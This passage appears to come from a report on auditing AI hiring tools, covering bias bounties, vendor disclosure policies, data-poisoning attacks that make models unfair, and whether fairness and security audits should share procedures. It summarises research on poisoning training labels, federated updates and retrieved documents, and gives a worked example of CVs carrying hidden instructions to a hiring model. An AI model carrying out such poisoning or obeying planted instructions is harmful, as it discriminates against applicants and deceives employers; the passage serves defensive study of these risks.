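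Their main warning is that a company offering a bounty needs staff and procedures, which they call "digestive systems", to deal with the reports it receives. Security teams have spent decades developing these systems, but a company that receives its first report of bias may have nobody responsible for checking it or authorised to order a new model.

They also found that bounty platforms tend to favour the companies that pay them, for instance when deciding whether a report can become public. The target company usually has the right to keep the report secret, so it could use a bounty to learn of a bias before anyone else and then say nothing. Twitter did better by letting entrants publish their findings.

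Kenway and colleagues had a good objection to Twitter's scoring, which gave more points for harms that affect more people. Finding a serious bias against transgender people would earn fewer points than finding an equally serious one against women, so entrants had a reason to ignore small groups. Twitter also did not publish the winners' scores, which made it harder for other organisers to learn from the system. The users who had first complained about the cropping received no reward.

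The Algorithmic Justice League had its own bounty project, which it later turned into the *Community Reporting of Algorithmic System Harms (CRASH) Project*. CRASH develops tools for people to report harm from algorithms, and draws on bug bounties and the experience of people who have been harmed.

### Later contests

Kucenko and colleagues searched for every programme that had paid outsiders to find bias in AI, and found five by November 2024. All the organisers were American, which may be partly because the search was in English.

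| Organiser | Started | Prizes | Task | Published result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter | 2021 | $7,000 | Find harms in image-cropping software | Five winning entries |
| Bias Buccaneers | 2022 | $16,000 | Build a model that labels skin tone, sex and age in artificial faces | None found |
| US Defense Department | 2024 | $24,000 | Find biased answers from a language model | Bias against pregnant women, and an assumption that senior officers are men |
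| Bugcrowd | 2024 | Set by each client | Find bias in clients' language models | Private |
| Humane Intelligence | 2024 | About $10,000 per contest | Varies | Winners named for the first three contests |

Some of these contests had little to do with finding bias in a deployed system. Bias Buccaneers, run by people who had organised Twitter's bounty, asked entrants to build their own models and scored the models partly on differences in accuracy between groups. Humane Intelligence's second contest was about detecting extremist images, and its third about choosing sites for planting trees in India.

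Humane Intelligence's first contest was closer to red teaming. It used data from a public exercise the organisation had held in 2023 at DEF CON, a hacker conference. Majumdar and colleagues call that exercise the largest AI red-teaming event up to that time. Beginners looked for gaps in the data and wrote prompts that produced harmful answers about the missing topics. Advanced entrants built a model to predict how likely a prompt was to produce such an answer. Bias was one of three categories, alongside factual errors and misleading answers.

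The Defense Department's contest did test a working language model, and its winner, security professional Keith Hoodlet, found clear faults. The department planned a second contest, but Kucenko and colleagues found no sign of it. They also found that the Bias Buccaneers website no longer worked.

Only Humane Intelligence has clearly kept running public contests. Its last self-hosted bounty ended in November 2025, according to its *You can help fix AI*, and it has since moved its contests to Zindi, a platform for data science competitions. Zindi's *Bias Bounty Mapping Equity Challenge* (2026) offered $10,000 and ran from 28 August to 31 October. Entrants worked on gaps in map data, so this contest also did not test how a commercial AI product treats people.

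The research company Forrester expected half a dozen companies, mainly in finance, to launch bias bounties in 2022, one of its analysts told Communications of the ACM. But Kucenko and colleagues found that Twitter was still the only company to have held a public one for its own AI. The analyst said companies were reluctant because a bounty could expose them to regulators and bad publicity. Employers in New York have a similar reason not to publish their audits.

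Companies do pay for reports of other AI risks. OpenAI's *Bio Bug Bounty* (2026) offers $50,000 for a single method that gets past all the safeguards in its biology test. That is more than twice the total prize money in the largest bias bounty.

It is also unclear whether bias bounties reach the people most likely to notice bias. Twitter reported successful entries from people without expertise in machine learning, but Kucenko and colleagues found that most winners across the contests had quantitative backgrounds, often in AI. Reporting a bias could also force someone to reveal their sexuality, a concern raised by participants in a workshop on queer people's views of bias bounties.

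### From a striking example to a rate

A bounty can show that a fault exists, but the number of reports is a poor measure of how common it is. Suppose 40 people test one hiring tool and find 12 examples of bias, while 400 people test another and find 30. The second tool might still be fairer, since ten times as many people were looking for faults. An absence of reports is also weak evidence that a system has no faults. Patrick Hall, a judge in Twitter's contest, noted in Fortune's *Why Microsoft and Twitter are turning to bug bounties* (2021) that a company that has found no bugs in its AI may still have some that other people are exploiting.

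A bounty, like red teaming, can't show how often a tool fails real applicants, and testers have no reason to report cases where the tool worked. A bounty that rewards only the first report also loses some useful evidence, since a fault that many people find independently is probably easy to trigger.

An auditor can follow up a bounty report by measuring how often the fault occurs. Suppose a tester finds that mentioning maternity leave changed one recommendation to a rejection. The auditor could take a random sample of 1,000 applications that the tool recommended, add the same line to each, and resubmit them. If the tool now rejected 30, the estimated rate would be 3%, with a margin of error of about one percentage point. If only 2% of recommended applicants mention maternity leave, the fault would affect about six in every 10,000 recommended applicants. The auditor would also need to add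 an unrelated line of similar length to the original versions of the same applications, to check whether any added text leads to rejections.

Contest organisers can also require measurements from the start. In the 2026 contest on Zindi, every entry received a scorecard showing how gaps in the maps differed between, for example, rural and urban areas.

Kucenko and colleagues describe a more ambitious design by Globus-Harris and colleagues. An entrant must identify a group of people for whom a model performs badly and submit a better model for that group. The organiser tests both models on data the entrant hasn't seen. If the new model makes fewer errors, the organiser uses it for that group and keeps the old one for everybody else. The reward depends on the size of both the group and the improvement. If a new model reduced the error rate by 10 percentage points for 5% of applicants, for example,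 the overall rate would fall by half a point.

In a trial with 83 students in 36 teams, those who combined their own analysis with automated searches did better than those who relied on automation alone. This suggests that people can notice groups that software misses. The design also requires entrants to show a measurable improvement, so they aren't rewarded for finding a single unlucky answer.

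It has two drawbacks for a hiring tool. The organiser can only measure errors against recorded outcomes, so a new model that copied biased promotion decisions would look like an improvement. Using a separate model for women could also count as disparate treatment under US law. As in Twitter's contest, small groups are also worth less to entrants, because the reward grows with the size of the group.

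### Where a tester can report bias

Between contests, someone who finds bias in an AI product has to use whatever reporting channel the vendor offers. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) examined the disclosure policies of 264 companies that sell AI products. Of these companies, 36% had no public policy or contact for reporting flaws, and only 18% mentioned AI risks. About 40% paid for valid reports, though mostly under rules written for ordinary software.

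The researchers then counted how often the policies accepted or excluded particular AI flaws.

| Flaw | Times accepted | Times excluded | Share accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to data without permission | 9 | 0 | 100% |
| Model extraction | 9 | 1 | 90% |
| Data poisoning | 6 | 1 | 86% |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 | 71% |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 | 45% |
| Jailbreaking (getting past a model's safety rules) | 3 | 8 | 27% |
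| Hallucination (false statements presented as fact) | 1 | 6 | 14% |

These percentages cover only the policies that mention each flaw, so they describe a small minority of vendors. In places the paper also gives 17% for hallucination and 42% for harmful output, but the figures above match its own counts. With either set of figures, vendors usually accept reports of flaws that threaten their data or intellectual property, and more often exclude flaws in the model's output.

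Bias mostly falls into the second category. Only 5% of vendors accepted reports about content safety, which includes discrimination, toxic language and misinformation, but these problems made up 41% of 320 public incidents involving the vendors. The contrast is somewhat exaggerated, because the incidents come largely from news reports and journalists are more likely to hear about an offensive chatbot than a security flaw that a company quietly fixed. Still, people who find discrimination usually have no formal programme to report it to.

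There are exceptions. The travel company Skyscanner gives testers a sample query for what it calls "AI Bias Testing". In 2024, some vendors introduced rewards for reporting particular problems, such as bias. Others, including OpenAI, accepted reports about their models' behaviour through a separate form or email address but offered no reward. Piao and colleagues collected the policies up to August 2025. Vendors were changing them quickly, so some have probably changed since.

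Some vendors said they excluded these flaws because the behaviour was expected, had no effect on security or could not be reproduced reliably. OpenAI argued that problems with a model are not separate flaws that it can fix directly, and Google said that "abuse risks are often inherent to product features". These are reasonable grounds for keeping such reports out of a programme designed for quick patches, but not for leaving people nowhere to send them, since a flaw that the vendor can't fix quickly may harm people for longer. Piao and colleagues recommend that vendors at least track such problems through dedicated channels and share data with researchers, even if their security programmes don't accept the reports.

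Testers also need to know whether a company might sue them or close their accounts. A safe-harbour clause is a promise not to take legal action against people who follow the programme's rules. Piao and colleagues found such a clause in 67% of the policies that mentioned AI, but only 18% of the others. A tester who finds bias in an ordinary hiring product may therefore have less protection than one who attacks a well-known chatbot.

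In *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), Longpre, Klyman and colleagues proposed a broader system for reporting flaws of all kinds in general-purpose AI. Piao and colleagues summarise the proposal as calling for standardised reports, legal protection for testers, and a way to pass reports along the supply chain. A company could then accept a report of bias without classing it as a security vulnerability.

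The last part of the proposal matters for hiring tools built on another company's language model. Suppose a tester finds that such a tool marks down applicants who mention a disability. The tester can't tell whether the cause is the employer's instructions, the vendor's software or the underlying model. If it is the model, other vendors' tools may have the same fault. Under the proposal, one report could reach all of these companies, whereas at present the tester might have to work out which model the tool uses and contact each company separately. Piao and colleagues found that 48% of companies that provide models mentioned AI flaws in their policies, compared with 17% of other AI vendors, so the company that sells the tool is less likely than the model's provider to have a suitable policy.

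A standard report could also include how many times the tester tried, how often the fault appeared and which version of the tool they used. Those details would help an auditor plan a proper measurement. Legal protection would be harder to standardise, because a company can only promise not to pursue its own claims. If the hiring vendor offered a safe harbour and the model's developer did not, the developer could still close the tester's account.

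## Can an attack make a system unfair, and can a defence?

Someone who can alter a system's training data can make it treat one group worse while its overall accuracy barely changes. Some defences against attackers reduce accuracy mostly for small groups, and some methods of making a model fairer also make it easier to attack. Nearly all the evidence comes from experiments on models that researchers trained themselves, so it doesn't show how often this happens to deployed systems.

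### Training data that makes a model unfair

Overall accuracy is a poor way to detect this kind of attack. Suppose the hiring tool assesses 10,000 applicants, of whom 600 are over 55, and 120 of those 600 would do the job well. If corrupted training data raises the false negative rate for older applicants from 20% to 50%, the tool wrongly rejects 36 more people, but its overall accuracy falls by only 0.36 percentage points. Most owners would attribute such a small change to chance.

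Solans, Biggio and Castillo (2020) ran one of the first experiments on attacks against fairness in *Poisoning Attacks on Algorithmic Fairness*. They added false records to data on 6,167 people from ProPublica's COMPAS investigation, which widened the gaps between groups and had a more modest effect on accuracy. A standard attack designed to reduce accuracy harmed fairness far less. *Exacerbating Algorithmic Bias through Fairness Attacks* (2020) found the same, so a security reviewer who simulates only the standard attack learns little about the risk to fairness.

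The damage also depends on the type of model, as Chan and Tong (2025) found in *Adversarial Bias*. They attacked four types of model trained on COMPAS data, using both their own method and one from 2020. The gap in the table is the larger of the differences between men and women in true positive rate and false positive rate. All figures are changes in percentage points.

| Type of model | 2020 attack: accuracy | 2020 attack: gap | 2025 attack: accuracy | 2025 attack: gap |
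|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | −0.3 | +33.6 | −28.1 | +77.0 |
| Naive Bayes | −1.5 | +13.2 | −41.9 | +77.5 |
| Decision tree | −1.3 | −5.0 | −30.6 | +77.5 |
| Nearest neighbours | −5.3 | +3.4 | −4.4 | +15.9 |

The 2020 attack on logistic regression, a simple and widely used type of model, is the clearest case of a large gap with almost no loss of accuracy. The same attack slightly narrowed the gap in a decision tree. Chan and Tong's own attack did more harm, but it lowered accuracy by 28 points, which a vendor would almost certainly notice. Both attacks added as many false records as there were real ones, which few attackers could do unnoticed.

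In *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2024), Kulkarni, Chan and colleagues changed only the labels in a set of 26,684 chest X-rays, marking some of one group's pneumonia cases as healthy before training a model to detect the disease. When they relabelled three quarters of the women's cases, the model missed significantly more pneumonia in women, but its overall performance did not change significantly.

The AUC for women alone did not change significantly either. This can happen because the AUC depends only on the order of the scores. If every woman with pneumonia gets a lower score but still ranks above the healthy women, the AUC stays the same even though more of the sick women fall below the threshold for a diagnosis.

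Checking for a gap between groups can fail too. Patients aged 20 or under still had a false negative rate 4 points below the overall rate when half of their cases were relabelled, but 5 points above it when three quarters were. Neither difference was statistically significant, because the group was small. At some level of relabelling in between, the two rates would have been equal, and an auditor looking only for a gap would have passed a sabotaged model.

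Kulkarni and colleagues found the harm by comparing each group's false negative rate before and after the attack, so their description of these attacks as undetectable is too strong. The comparison requires test records that the attacker hasn't altered, which may rule out the vendor's own data.

*Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks* (Jagielski and Severi, 2020) proves that, under some assumptions, no defence can stop an attack aimed at one group within the population. Such an attack needs no special trigger, because it causes the model to make mistakes on ordinary members of that group.

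### Shared training and retrieved documents

An attacker may be able to make a model unfair without access to the vendor's records. In collaborative learning, several organisations train a shared model by sending it updates while keeping their data private. *Fairis* (2026) describes two earlier attacks in which harmful updates made the shared model less fair. One preserved overall accuracy, and the other increased the disparity between groups by up to 90%. The paper proposes a defence that limits each participant's influence on the model.

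Many language model products look up documents before answering, and an attacker can plant biased ones. *Bias Amplification in RAG* (2025) tested this attack on four language models. All four gave more biased answers to BBQ questions about gender, including GPT-4o mini, which had been the fairest before the attack. *Retrieved But Not Reliable* (2026), a survey of attacks on these products, reports that most fairness attacks target one demographic group on selected questions.

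An average score over many questions could easily miss such a narrow attack. Testing the language model without its documents would also miss it if the planted documents were the only problem. An audit of a tool like this should therefore use the same document collection as the live system.

### Some groups are easier to attack

The same attack can harm some groups more than others. Kulkarni and colleagues relabelled more and more of each group's cases and measured how quickly that group's false negative rate rose compared with the overall rate. In all three model designs they tested, patients aged 20 or under were the most vulnerable and those aged 40 to 60 the least. Women were more vulnerable than men in one design and less vulnerable in the other two, so the result for sex may not apply to other models.

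Some people are also easier to identify from a model. In membership inference, an attacker tries to find out whether a particular person's record was in the training data, exploiting the fact that models are often more confident about records they were trained on. If a clinic trained a model on its addiction patients, a correct guess would reveal that the person had been one of them.

*Auditing Fairness-Privacy Trade-offs* (Suleymanov, Novruzova and colleagues, 2026) tested this on six well-known datasets and an artificial one. The smallest subgroups were consistently the most exposed. The paper approximates a record's effect on the model's predictions as proportional to 1/n, where n is the number of training records in its group. One record in a group of 50 supplies 2% of what the model learns about that group, compared with 0.02% in a group of 5,000.

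Each subgroup in the study combined a protected trait with an outcome, such as bank customers under 25 who accepted an offer. A small subgroup could therefore consist of people from the majority who had a rare outcome. This makes the study stronger evidence that rare records are exposed than that minority groups always are.

Attackers can also try to guess a sensitive fact about someone in the data. *Are Your Sensitive Attributes Private?* (2022) found that the success of these attacks varied by sex, race, religion and occupation. In one test, the difference in attack success between men and women matched a difference in the model's accuracy (81.4% for men and 92.4% for women), but there was no such pattern for race, so an auditor can't tell from accuracy alone which group is most exposed.

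### Robustness training

Adversarial training is a common defence against altered inputs. The developer trains the model on altered inputs so that it learns to give the right answer anyway. *To be Robust or to be Fair* (2020) measured the side effects of this training using CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes.

| Class | Error on ordinary pictures | Error on altered pictures |
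|---|---|---|
| Cat (worst of the classes reported) | 32.8% | 82.4% |
| Average of all classes | 15.5% | 56.4% |
| Car (best) | 6.1% | 34.3% |

The differences between classes had been negligible with ordinary training. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Fairness* (2020) found gaps between classes in many datasets and types of model, and adversarial training seemed to widen them. The paper attributes these gaps partly to classes that look alike, which a model confuses more easily. Giving the weaker classes more weight in training reduced overall accuracy or robustness.

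However, image classes such as cats and cars are not protected groups. In a hiring tool, the classes would be good and poor applicants, and each would contain both men and women. Duddu, Szyller and Asokan (2023) also warn in *SoK: Unintended Interactions among Machine Learning Defenses and Risks* that records from rare classes may not belong to a minority group. The 2020 results are a good reason to check each group after adversarial training, but only weak evidence that the training will disadvantage minorities.

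### What differential privacy costs small groups

Differential privacy limits how much any one person's record can affect a result. For a trained model, the limit is roughly:

P(model trained with the record) ≤ e^ε × P(model trained without it)

This must hold for every possible model, and with the two sides swapped. A smaller ε (epsilon) gives stronger privacy. If ε is 1, one record can make a given model at most 2.7 times as likely. If ε is 8, a common setting for neural networks, the limit is almost 3,000 times. Real attacks usually reveal much less than the limit allows.

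The usual method is DP-SGD. A model learns in small steps, and at each step every record pulls the model's weights in the direction that would reduce the model's error on that record. DP-SGD caps the strength of each pull, which is called clipping, and then adds random noise to the total. Models tend to make larger errors on unfamiliar records, so these records pull hardest and clipping weakens their pull the most. The noise also obscures the pull of small groups. If each record pulls with a strength of 1 and the noise has a typical strength of 10, a thousand similar records together pull 100 times as hard as the noise, while ten only match it.

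*Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy* (Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov, 2019) demonstrated the effect with a model that guessed sex from photographs. The model was less accurate for Black faces than for white faces, and the gap was larger with DP-SGD. *Removing Disparate Impact of Differentially Private Stochastic Gradient Descent on Model Accuracy* (2020) reported a test in which accuracy fell by 7 percentage points for well-represented classes and by 68 for an under-represented one. But in two datasets about people, including US census records, the minority group did not always lose more accuracy.

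Some groups also get less privacy from the same defence. *Individual Privacy Accounting for Differentially Private Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2022) calculated a separate ε for each person. In another model that guessed sex from faces, the average ε was 35.1% higher for the racial group with the lowest accuracy than for the group with the highest.

The PATE method trains separate models on different parts of the data and adds noise to their votes. According to the review *SoK: Taming the Triangle* (2023), it causes smaller gaps than DP-SGD at similar levels of privacy, but doesn't eliminate them.

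Suleymanov and colleagues' 2026 results confirm that a defence can harm some groups much more than others, but the disadvantaged group isn't always the one harmed more. Differential privacy usually reduced membership inference to about the level of guessing. In the bank data, it changed the accuracy of one type of model as follows.

| Customers | Change in accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|
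| Under 25, declined the offer | +14.0 |
| 25 or over, declined | +3.4 |
| Under 25, accepted | −55.5 |
| 25 or over, accepted | −42.6 |

Most customers declined, so the model had probably learned to predict that nearly everyone would. Its accuracy for customers who accepted ended up below 5% in both age groups. As with the veterans' pneumonia model, the gap between the groups narrowed but neither group was better off.

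The privacy protection can also fail for people whose predictions it makes less accurate. At two intermediate privacy settings, accuracy for one small subgroup in the COMPAS data fell by up to 49 points, but under most of the fairness methods tested, its members could still be identified more reliably than by guessing.

### When a fairer model is easier to attack

Making a model fairer can weaken privacy. Chang and Shokri (2020), in *On the Privacy Risks of Algorithmic Fairness*, found that equalising error rates made training records easier to identify, especially those of the disadvantaged groups it was meant to help. The loss of privacy was greater when the data was more biased. *Data Privacy and Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2022) explains that a model may have to memorise more individual records to do as well on a small group as on a large one, and memorised records are easier to identify.

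In the newer study, Suleymanov and colleagues tested five fairness methods and found that they sometimes reduced the risk instead of increasing it. A method that constrains the model during training reduced the risk most in random forests, but did poorly in decision trees and neural networks. Another method, which adjusts a finished model's predictions, brought membership inference close to guessing but shifted errors between groups unpredictably. The methods generally kept overall accuracy within 1% to 3% of its original level, but accuracy for individual subgroups changed by up to 33%.

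Fairness constraints can also make poisoning more effective, according to *On Adversarial Bias and the Robustness of Fair Machine Learning* (Chang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020). Suppose a dataset has 10,000 records from one group and 100 from another, and an attacker adds 20 false records to the smaller group. The false records make up 0.2% of all the data but 17% of that group's records. If the constraint gives both groups equal importance, the false records carry about 8% of the total weight. The model may then become less accurate on the majority group to match its performance on the corrupted group.

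Models with tighter constraints were more vulnerable. Some became more discriminatory on new data than models with no constraint, although they still met the constraint on their training data. A vendor who checked fairness only on the training data would have missed the attack.

### Known and untested side effects

Duddu and colleagues review seven defences and eight risks, or 56 combinations. They suggest that most side effects come from overfitting, where a model does much better on its training data than on new data, and from memorising individual records. A defence that changes either can also change other risks that depend on it. They report the following effects on unfairness between groups.

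| Defence | Effect on unfairness |
|---|---|
| Adversarial training | Increases it |
| Removing unusual training records | Increases it |
| Watermarking (planting records that can later prove who owns a model) | Could increase it |
| Fingerprinting (comparing models to detect a copy) | Untested |
| Differential privacy | Increases it |
| Explaining decisions | Can reveal it, but explanations may be worse for some groups |

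Removing unusual records is a natural response to data poisoning, but members of a small group may look unusual only because the data contain few people like them. After a poisoning attack that targets older women, for example, a vendor could delete genuine records of older women.

The next table shows how fairness methods affect attacks.

| Attack | Effect of making the model fairer |
|---|---|
| Altered inputs | Easier |
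| Poisoned training data | Easier |
| Membership inference | Easier, though the 2026 results are mixed |
| Guessing a sensitive trait | Harder, unless the attacker knows which fairness method the developer used |
| Inferring the make-up of the training data | Harder with some methods |
| Reconstructing records | Harder in one test |
| Copying the model | Untested |

Many of these entries rest on only a few studies. The reviewers found no research on 14 of the 56 combinations, and tested two of those themselves using census data. In the first test, a fairness method made it harder to reconstruct people's records when the model used 10 inputs, but made no real difference with 20 or 30. It also reduced accuracy from 84.4% to 78.0%.

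In the second, they tested whether explanations of a model's decisions reveal the overall make-up of its training data. With 15 inputs, an attacker could tell up to 81% of the time whether women made up half or a tenth of the data, compared with 50% by guessing. With 35 inputs, the best result was 60%. That left 12 combinations untested when the review appeared.

### Testing again after each fix

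Whether a side effect helps or harms depends on the data, the model and the method, so the owner of a system can't just look it up. The safest rule is to remeasure the gaps between groups after every security fix and retest resistance to attack after every fairness fix.

If the hiring tool's vendor deletes suspicious training records, the auditor should compare each group's selection rate and false negative rate before and after, using applications that the attacker could not have altered. If the vendor retrains the tool to treat men and women more equally, the security reviewer should repeat the poisoning and membership inference tests and report the results for each group.

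## Should fairness audits and security audits share procedures?

It makes sense for an employer's fairness and security audits to share their first and last steps, since both begin with requests for much the same documents and end with a list of faults to repair. Sharing the tests makes much less sense, even if every security fix calls for a new fairness test and vice versa, because the two audits look for different kinds of failure.

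### How AI flaws resemble bias

In July 2022, two research centres at Georgetown and Stanford held a workshop where security specialists, AI researchers, lawyers and officials discussed whether companies could handle attacks on AI with the procedures they already use for ordinary software. *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* (Musser, Spring and colleagues, 2023) summarises the discussion and lists four ways in which AI flaws differ from ordinary software flaws. All four also apply to bias, as the right-hand column shows.

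| How AI flaws differ from ordinary flaws | The same feature in bias |
|---|---|
| They arise from the training data and method together, so they are hard to predict before training and to test for in full | A model trained on past promotions can learn the bias in them |
| A fix may require costly retraining, make the model worse at its normal work, or be impossible | Removing a bias can also require retraining and reduce accuracy |
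| They may appear or vanish when a company retrains the model, or affect only some customers' versions | An impact ratio can differ between versions and employers |
| People disagree about what counts as a flaw | People disagree about which fairness criterion matters |

Musser and colleagues illustrate the last difference with the example of someone wearing sunglasses in front of a face recognition camera. The person may be trying to defeat the system or may be wearing them for an unrelated reason.

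Several participants remarked that AI flaws may in some respects have more in common with algorithmic bias than with software flaws. This was expert opinion rather than a research finding, and the recommendation based on it was only that researchers who study attacks on AI consult bias researchers, who have long experience of how poor data and design choices cause harm.

Workshop participants thought that existing security procedures, such as CVE numbers, CVSS scores and coordinated disclosure, could probably cover many AI flaws, so they saw no need for a separate set. But they did not propose merging the two fields, and they warned companies not to hand AI flaws to their security teams without extra training and resources. These conclusions were about attacks, so they do not by themselves justify using the same procedures for bias. One reason for caution is that a security score can give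 a discriminatory hiring tool zero.

### Borrowing from information security

Galinkin (2022), who worked at the security company Rapid7, argues in *Towards a Responsible AI Development Lifecycle* that developers should treat unfairness the way security teams treat exploitable flaws, because fairness measures are difficult to satisfy and rarely remove every harm. Proving that a program has no exploitable flaws can take more work than writing it, so security teams accept that some will remain. They try to reduce the number, notice attacks quickly and respond well.

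The proposal has five steps: planning, design review, harm modelling, penetration testing and incident response. In the design review, developers ask how they would detect a change in the data, and whether their logs would let them find a decision that someone complained about. Harm modelling extends the threat model to include harm the system causes without an attacker. For example, one dataset for training malware detectors records the language of the computer on which each file was made. A detector could learn to associate Chinese with malware and block legitimate Chinese software.

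In a penetration test, a trusted team tests a system using an attacker's methods. Galinkin would have the team look for hidden harms as well. The team would also test the whole system, because stages after the model can correct its bias or make it worse.

Incident response may be the most useful of these ideas, because an employer that discovers a serious bias still has to handle that day's applications. Galinkin recommends deciding in advance what will replace the system if it has to be switched off. A court could let judges decide without a risk score, as they did before, and an employer could have recruiters read the CVs. Staff then check what has changed since the system last worked acceptably, fix the cause and try to make amends to the people harmed.

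Galinkin did not test the proposal on a real system. The proposal also assumes that organisations have the necessary skills, and Galinkin says most do not. A survey cited in the paper found that only 3 of 28 organisations tested the security of their machine learning systems. That was in 2021, and the proportion has probably risen since, but a company with no procedure for testing AI security has little to share with its fairness auditors.

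The AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, also brought security practitioners and bias researchers together for a workshop. The workshop's premise was that attacks, bugs and simple misuse can all cause harm, and that the harm depends on where people use the system. The institute's summary lists topics for discussion but no findings.

### Where a full merger would go wrong

Security means protecting a system from outsiders, while safety means preventing the system from harming people. Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, argues that AI researchers have overlooked this distinction when borrowing methods. Bias is a safety problem. If nobody wants to attack a hiring tool, its threat model will be empty even if the tool rejects many qualified women.

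Khlaaf would instead start from hazards, the conditions that can lead to harm, and rate each one by its severity and likelihood. A threat can count as one type of hazard, so a broad assessment of harm can include security, whereas bias is hard to fit into a security review. In one of the paper's examples, a language model that produces biased text is rated "critical" in severity, with a likelihood between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10. The paper does not explain how to estimate such likelihoods, but a fairness audit can help because it measures how often a system fails each group.

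Khlaaf also criticises the use of failure modes and effects analysis for AI. Raji, Smart and colleagues had recommended this aerospace method for internal audits. According to Khlaaf, the method suits hardware parts that fail at random and at known rates. A biased model's errors instead follow from its design and training data.

Borrowed security terms can mislead buyers as well as auditors. An employer told that a hiring tool has passed red teaming could wrongly conclude that the vendor can detect and stop an intruder, when the testers only looked for harmful answers. Khlaaf warns that using security terms without the matching rigour can create a false sense of assurance. Official documents borrow these terms too. CEN-CENELEC's technical report on bias, *CEN/CLC ISO/IEC/TR 24027:2023* (2023), refers to "bias-related vulnerabilities", although a biased model need not violate any security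 policy.

Security and fairness tests also need different samples, because a security tester looks for the worst inputs and a fairness auditor needs typical ones. If one in 10,000 variations of a CV tricked the tool into recommending an unqualified applicant, a program that submitted 30,000 variations would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one that works, and whoever ran the program could then share it. If the tool misjudged one in 10,000 women at random, a fairness auditor would rightly ignore those errors.

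Fairness audits can have adversaries too. *Access Denied* (2025) warns that companies could be "faking fairness" by altering data before auditors see them. Ajarra and Basu, whose method audits a model with few queries, treat the owner as a possible adversary and try to stop the audit from revealing enough to copy the model. *Quantitative Auditing of AI Fairness with Differentially Private Synthetic Data* (2025) points out that real records also make auditors a target for data breaches. A security specialist could help a fairness auditor with all of these problems, even if their audits share no tests.

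Security failures and unfair decisions usually harm different people. An attack on the hiring tool harms the employer, though a leak of applications would harm applicants too. The employer therefore has a strong reason to fix what a security review finds. Unfair rejections mainly harm applicants, who don't commission the audit and may not see its results. A joint audit that reported only to the employer would serve security better than fairness, so the fairness results should also go to a regulator or the public.

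Sharing procedures creates a conflict over secrecy, since coordinated disclosure keeps flaws private at first. At the 2022 workshop, many participants thought developers should disclose important trade-offs between security, performance, robustness and fairness, but many also opposed publishing every vulnerability. An auditor can usually satisfy both concerns by publishing the results for each group and withholding the details of any working attack. This is harder when people can exploit the bias itself. If a hiring tool favours CVs that mention a particular sport, publishing that fact would show every applicant what to add.

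The legal tests also differ. Musser and colleagues explain that most US companies face no comprehensive cybersecurity law, though the Federal Trade Commission has pursued companies that failed to take "reasonable" measures to protect customers' data. A company can take reasonable measures and still suffer a breach. A disparate impact case starts from the results for each group, so evidence of a careful process may help the company less.

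The need for different skills is a weaker objection to sharing procedures, because two specialists can work on one audit. Someone who is good at prompt injection shouldn't also have to decide whether a gap in selection rates is significant.

A shared budget might also lead companies to neglect fairness, though nobody seems to have measured whether this happens. In 2023, Musser and colleagues were more worried about security, noting that much of the policy attention to AI had gone to bias and that by some counts less than 1% of academic AI research dealt with attacks on machine learning. Fairness now looks more at risk, because AI vendors accept reports of threats to their data more readily than reports of harmful output, and the evaluators embedded at Anthropic and OpenAI have not said that they test for discrimination. A company that combines the audits should therefore give each its own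 budget and its own result, so that a good security score can't compensate for a bad fairness one.

### Which steps to share

These objections apply to some steps of an audit much more than others.

| Step | Share it? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Inventory | Yes | Both audits need the same list of model versions, data, software, thresholds and people |
| Scope | Partly | One meeting can set the boundary, but security needs a threat model and fairness needs groups, measures and limits |
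| Access | Partly | Both can use one test copy and one set of logs, but few people should see data on race or sex |
| Test | No | Security testers search for inputs that cause failure, while fairness auditors need representative samples |
| Severity | No | Harm to data and systems and unfair treatment of people have no common scale |
| Disclosure | Partly | One office can receive all reports, but the rules on publishing them differ |
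| Repair | Yes | A fix for one kind of fault can cause the other |
| Monitoring | Partly | The same logs and version changes matter to both, but the alarms measure different things |

EU law gives a further reason to restrict access to data about race and other sensitive traits. Article 4a, which an amendment of July 2026 added to the AI Act, lets companies use such data to detect and correct bias. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) says the article builds on Article 10(5), an earlier rule that covered only the providers of high-risk systems. According to DLA Piper, those providers may use the data only where strictly necessary and where other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not work. Conditions also apply to re-use.

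An employer should therefore not assume that its security team can use the same records. Security testers sometimes need results by group, because attacks and defences can affect some groups more than others. The fairness auditor can calculate these results and pass on only the group totals.

Separate severity ratings make it harder to decide which fault to repair first. A CVSS score of 7.5 and an impact ratio of 0.7 can't sensibly be added or averaged. A simple solution is to keep two ranked lists and start with the top fault on each. If the same engineers have to fix both, an executive should choose the order and record why.

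### When the supplier updates the model

Suppose the supplier of the hiring tool releases a new version with a filter that blocks CVs containing instructions to the model. The employer records the new version in the shared inventory, which triggers both audits, and puts a copy in a test environment.

The security reviewer submits 200 CVs that contain such instructions, mostly in hidden text. The fairness auditor reruns 2,000 past applications, half from men and half from women, through the old and new versions. Both repeat their tests after the supplier repairs the filter.

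| | Old version | New version | After repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks that worked, out of 200 | 120 | 2 | 8 |
| Men recommended, out of 1,000 | 500 | 490 | 498 |
| Women recommended, out of 1,000 | 470 | 380 | 465 |
| Impact ratio | 0.94 | 0.78 | 0.93 |

Reviewers who checked only security would have approved of the update, because it cut the success rate of attacks from 60% to 1%. The fairness test shows that the impact ratio has fallen below 0.8, but not why.

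The shared log shows that the filter blocked 90 women and 10 men whom the old version had recommended. It blocked many of the women because it treats any sentence addressed to the reader as an instruction, and they had written something like "please note that I took two years off to care for my children". In the log, the fairness auditor can see whom the filter blocked, and the security reviewer can see what triggered it.

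The supplier repairs the filter so that it deletes text a person could not see and lets the rest of the CV through. This restores most of the lost recommendations, but eight attacks now work because they put instructions in visible text. The employer could accept the repaired version if a recruiter reads every recommended CV, since a person would probably notice a sentence telling the software to recommend the applicant. An executive should approve this decision, and the audit report should mention the trade-off.

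The employer would send the eight working attacks to the supplier privately and publish the impact ratio. If the supplier had switched versions without notice, the blocked women would have been real applicants, and the employer would need to find them in the log and reconsider them.

### How the EU divides the work

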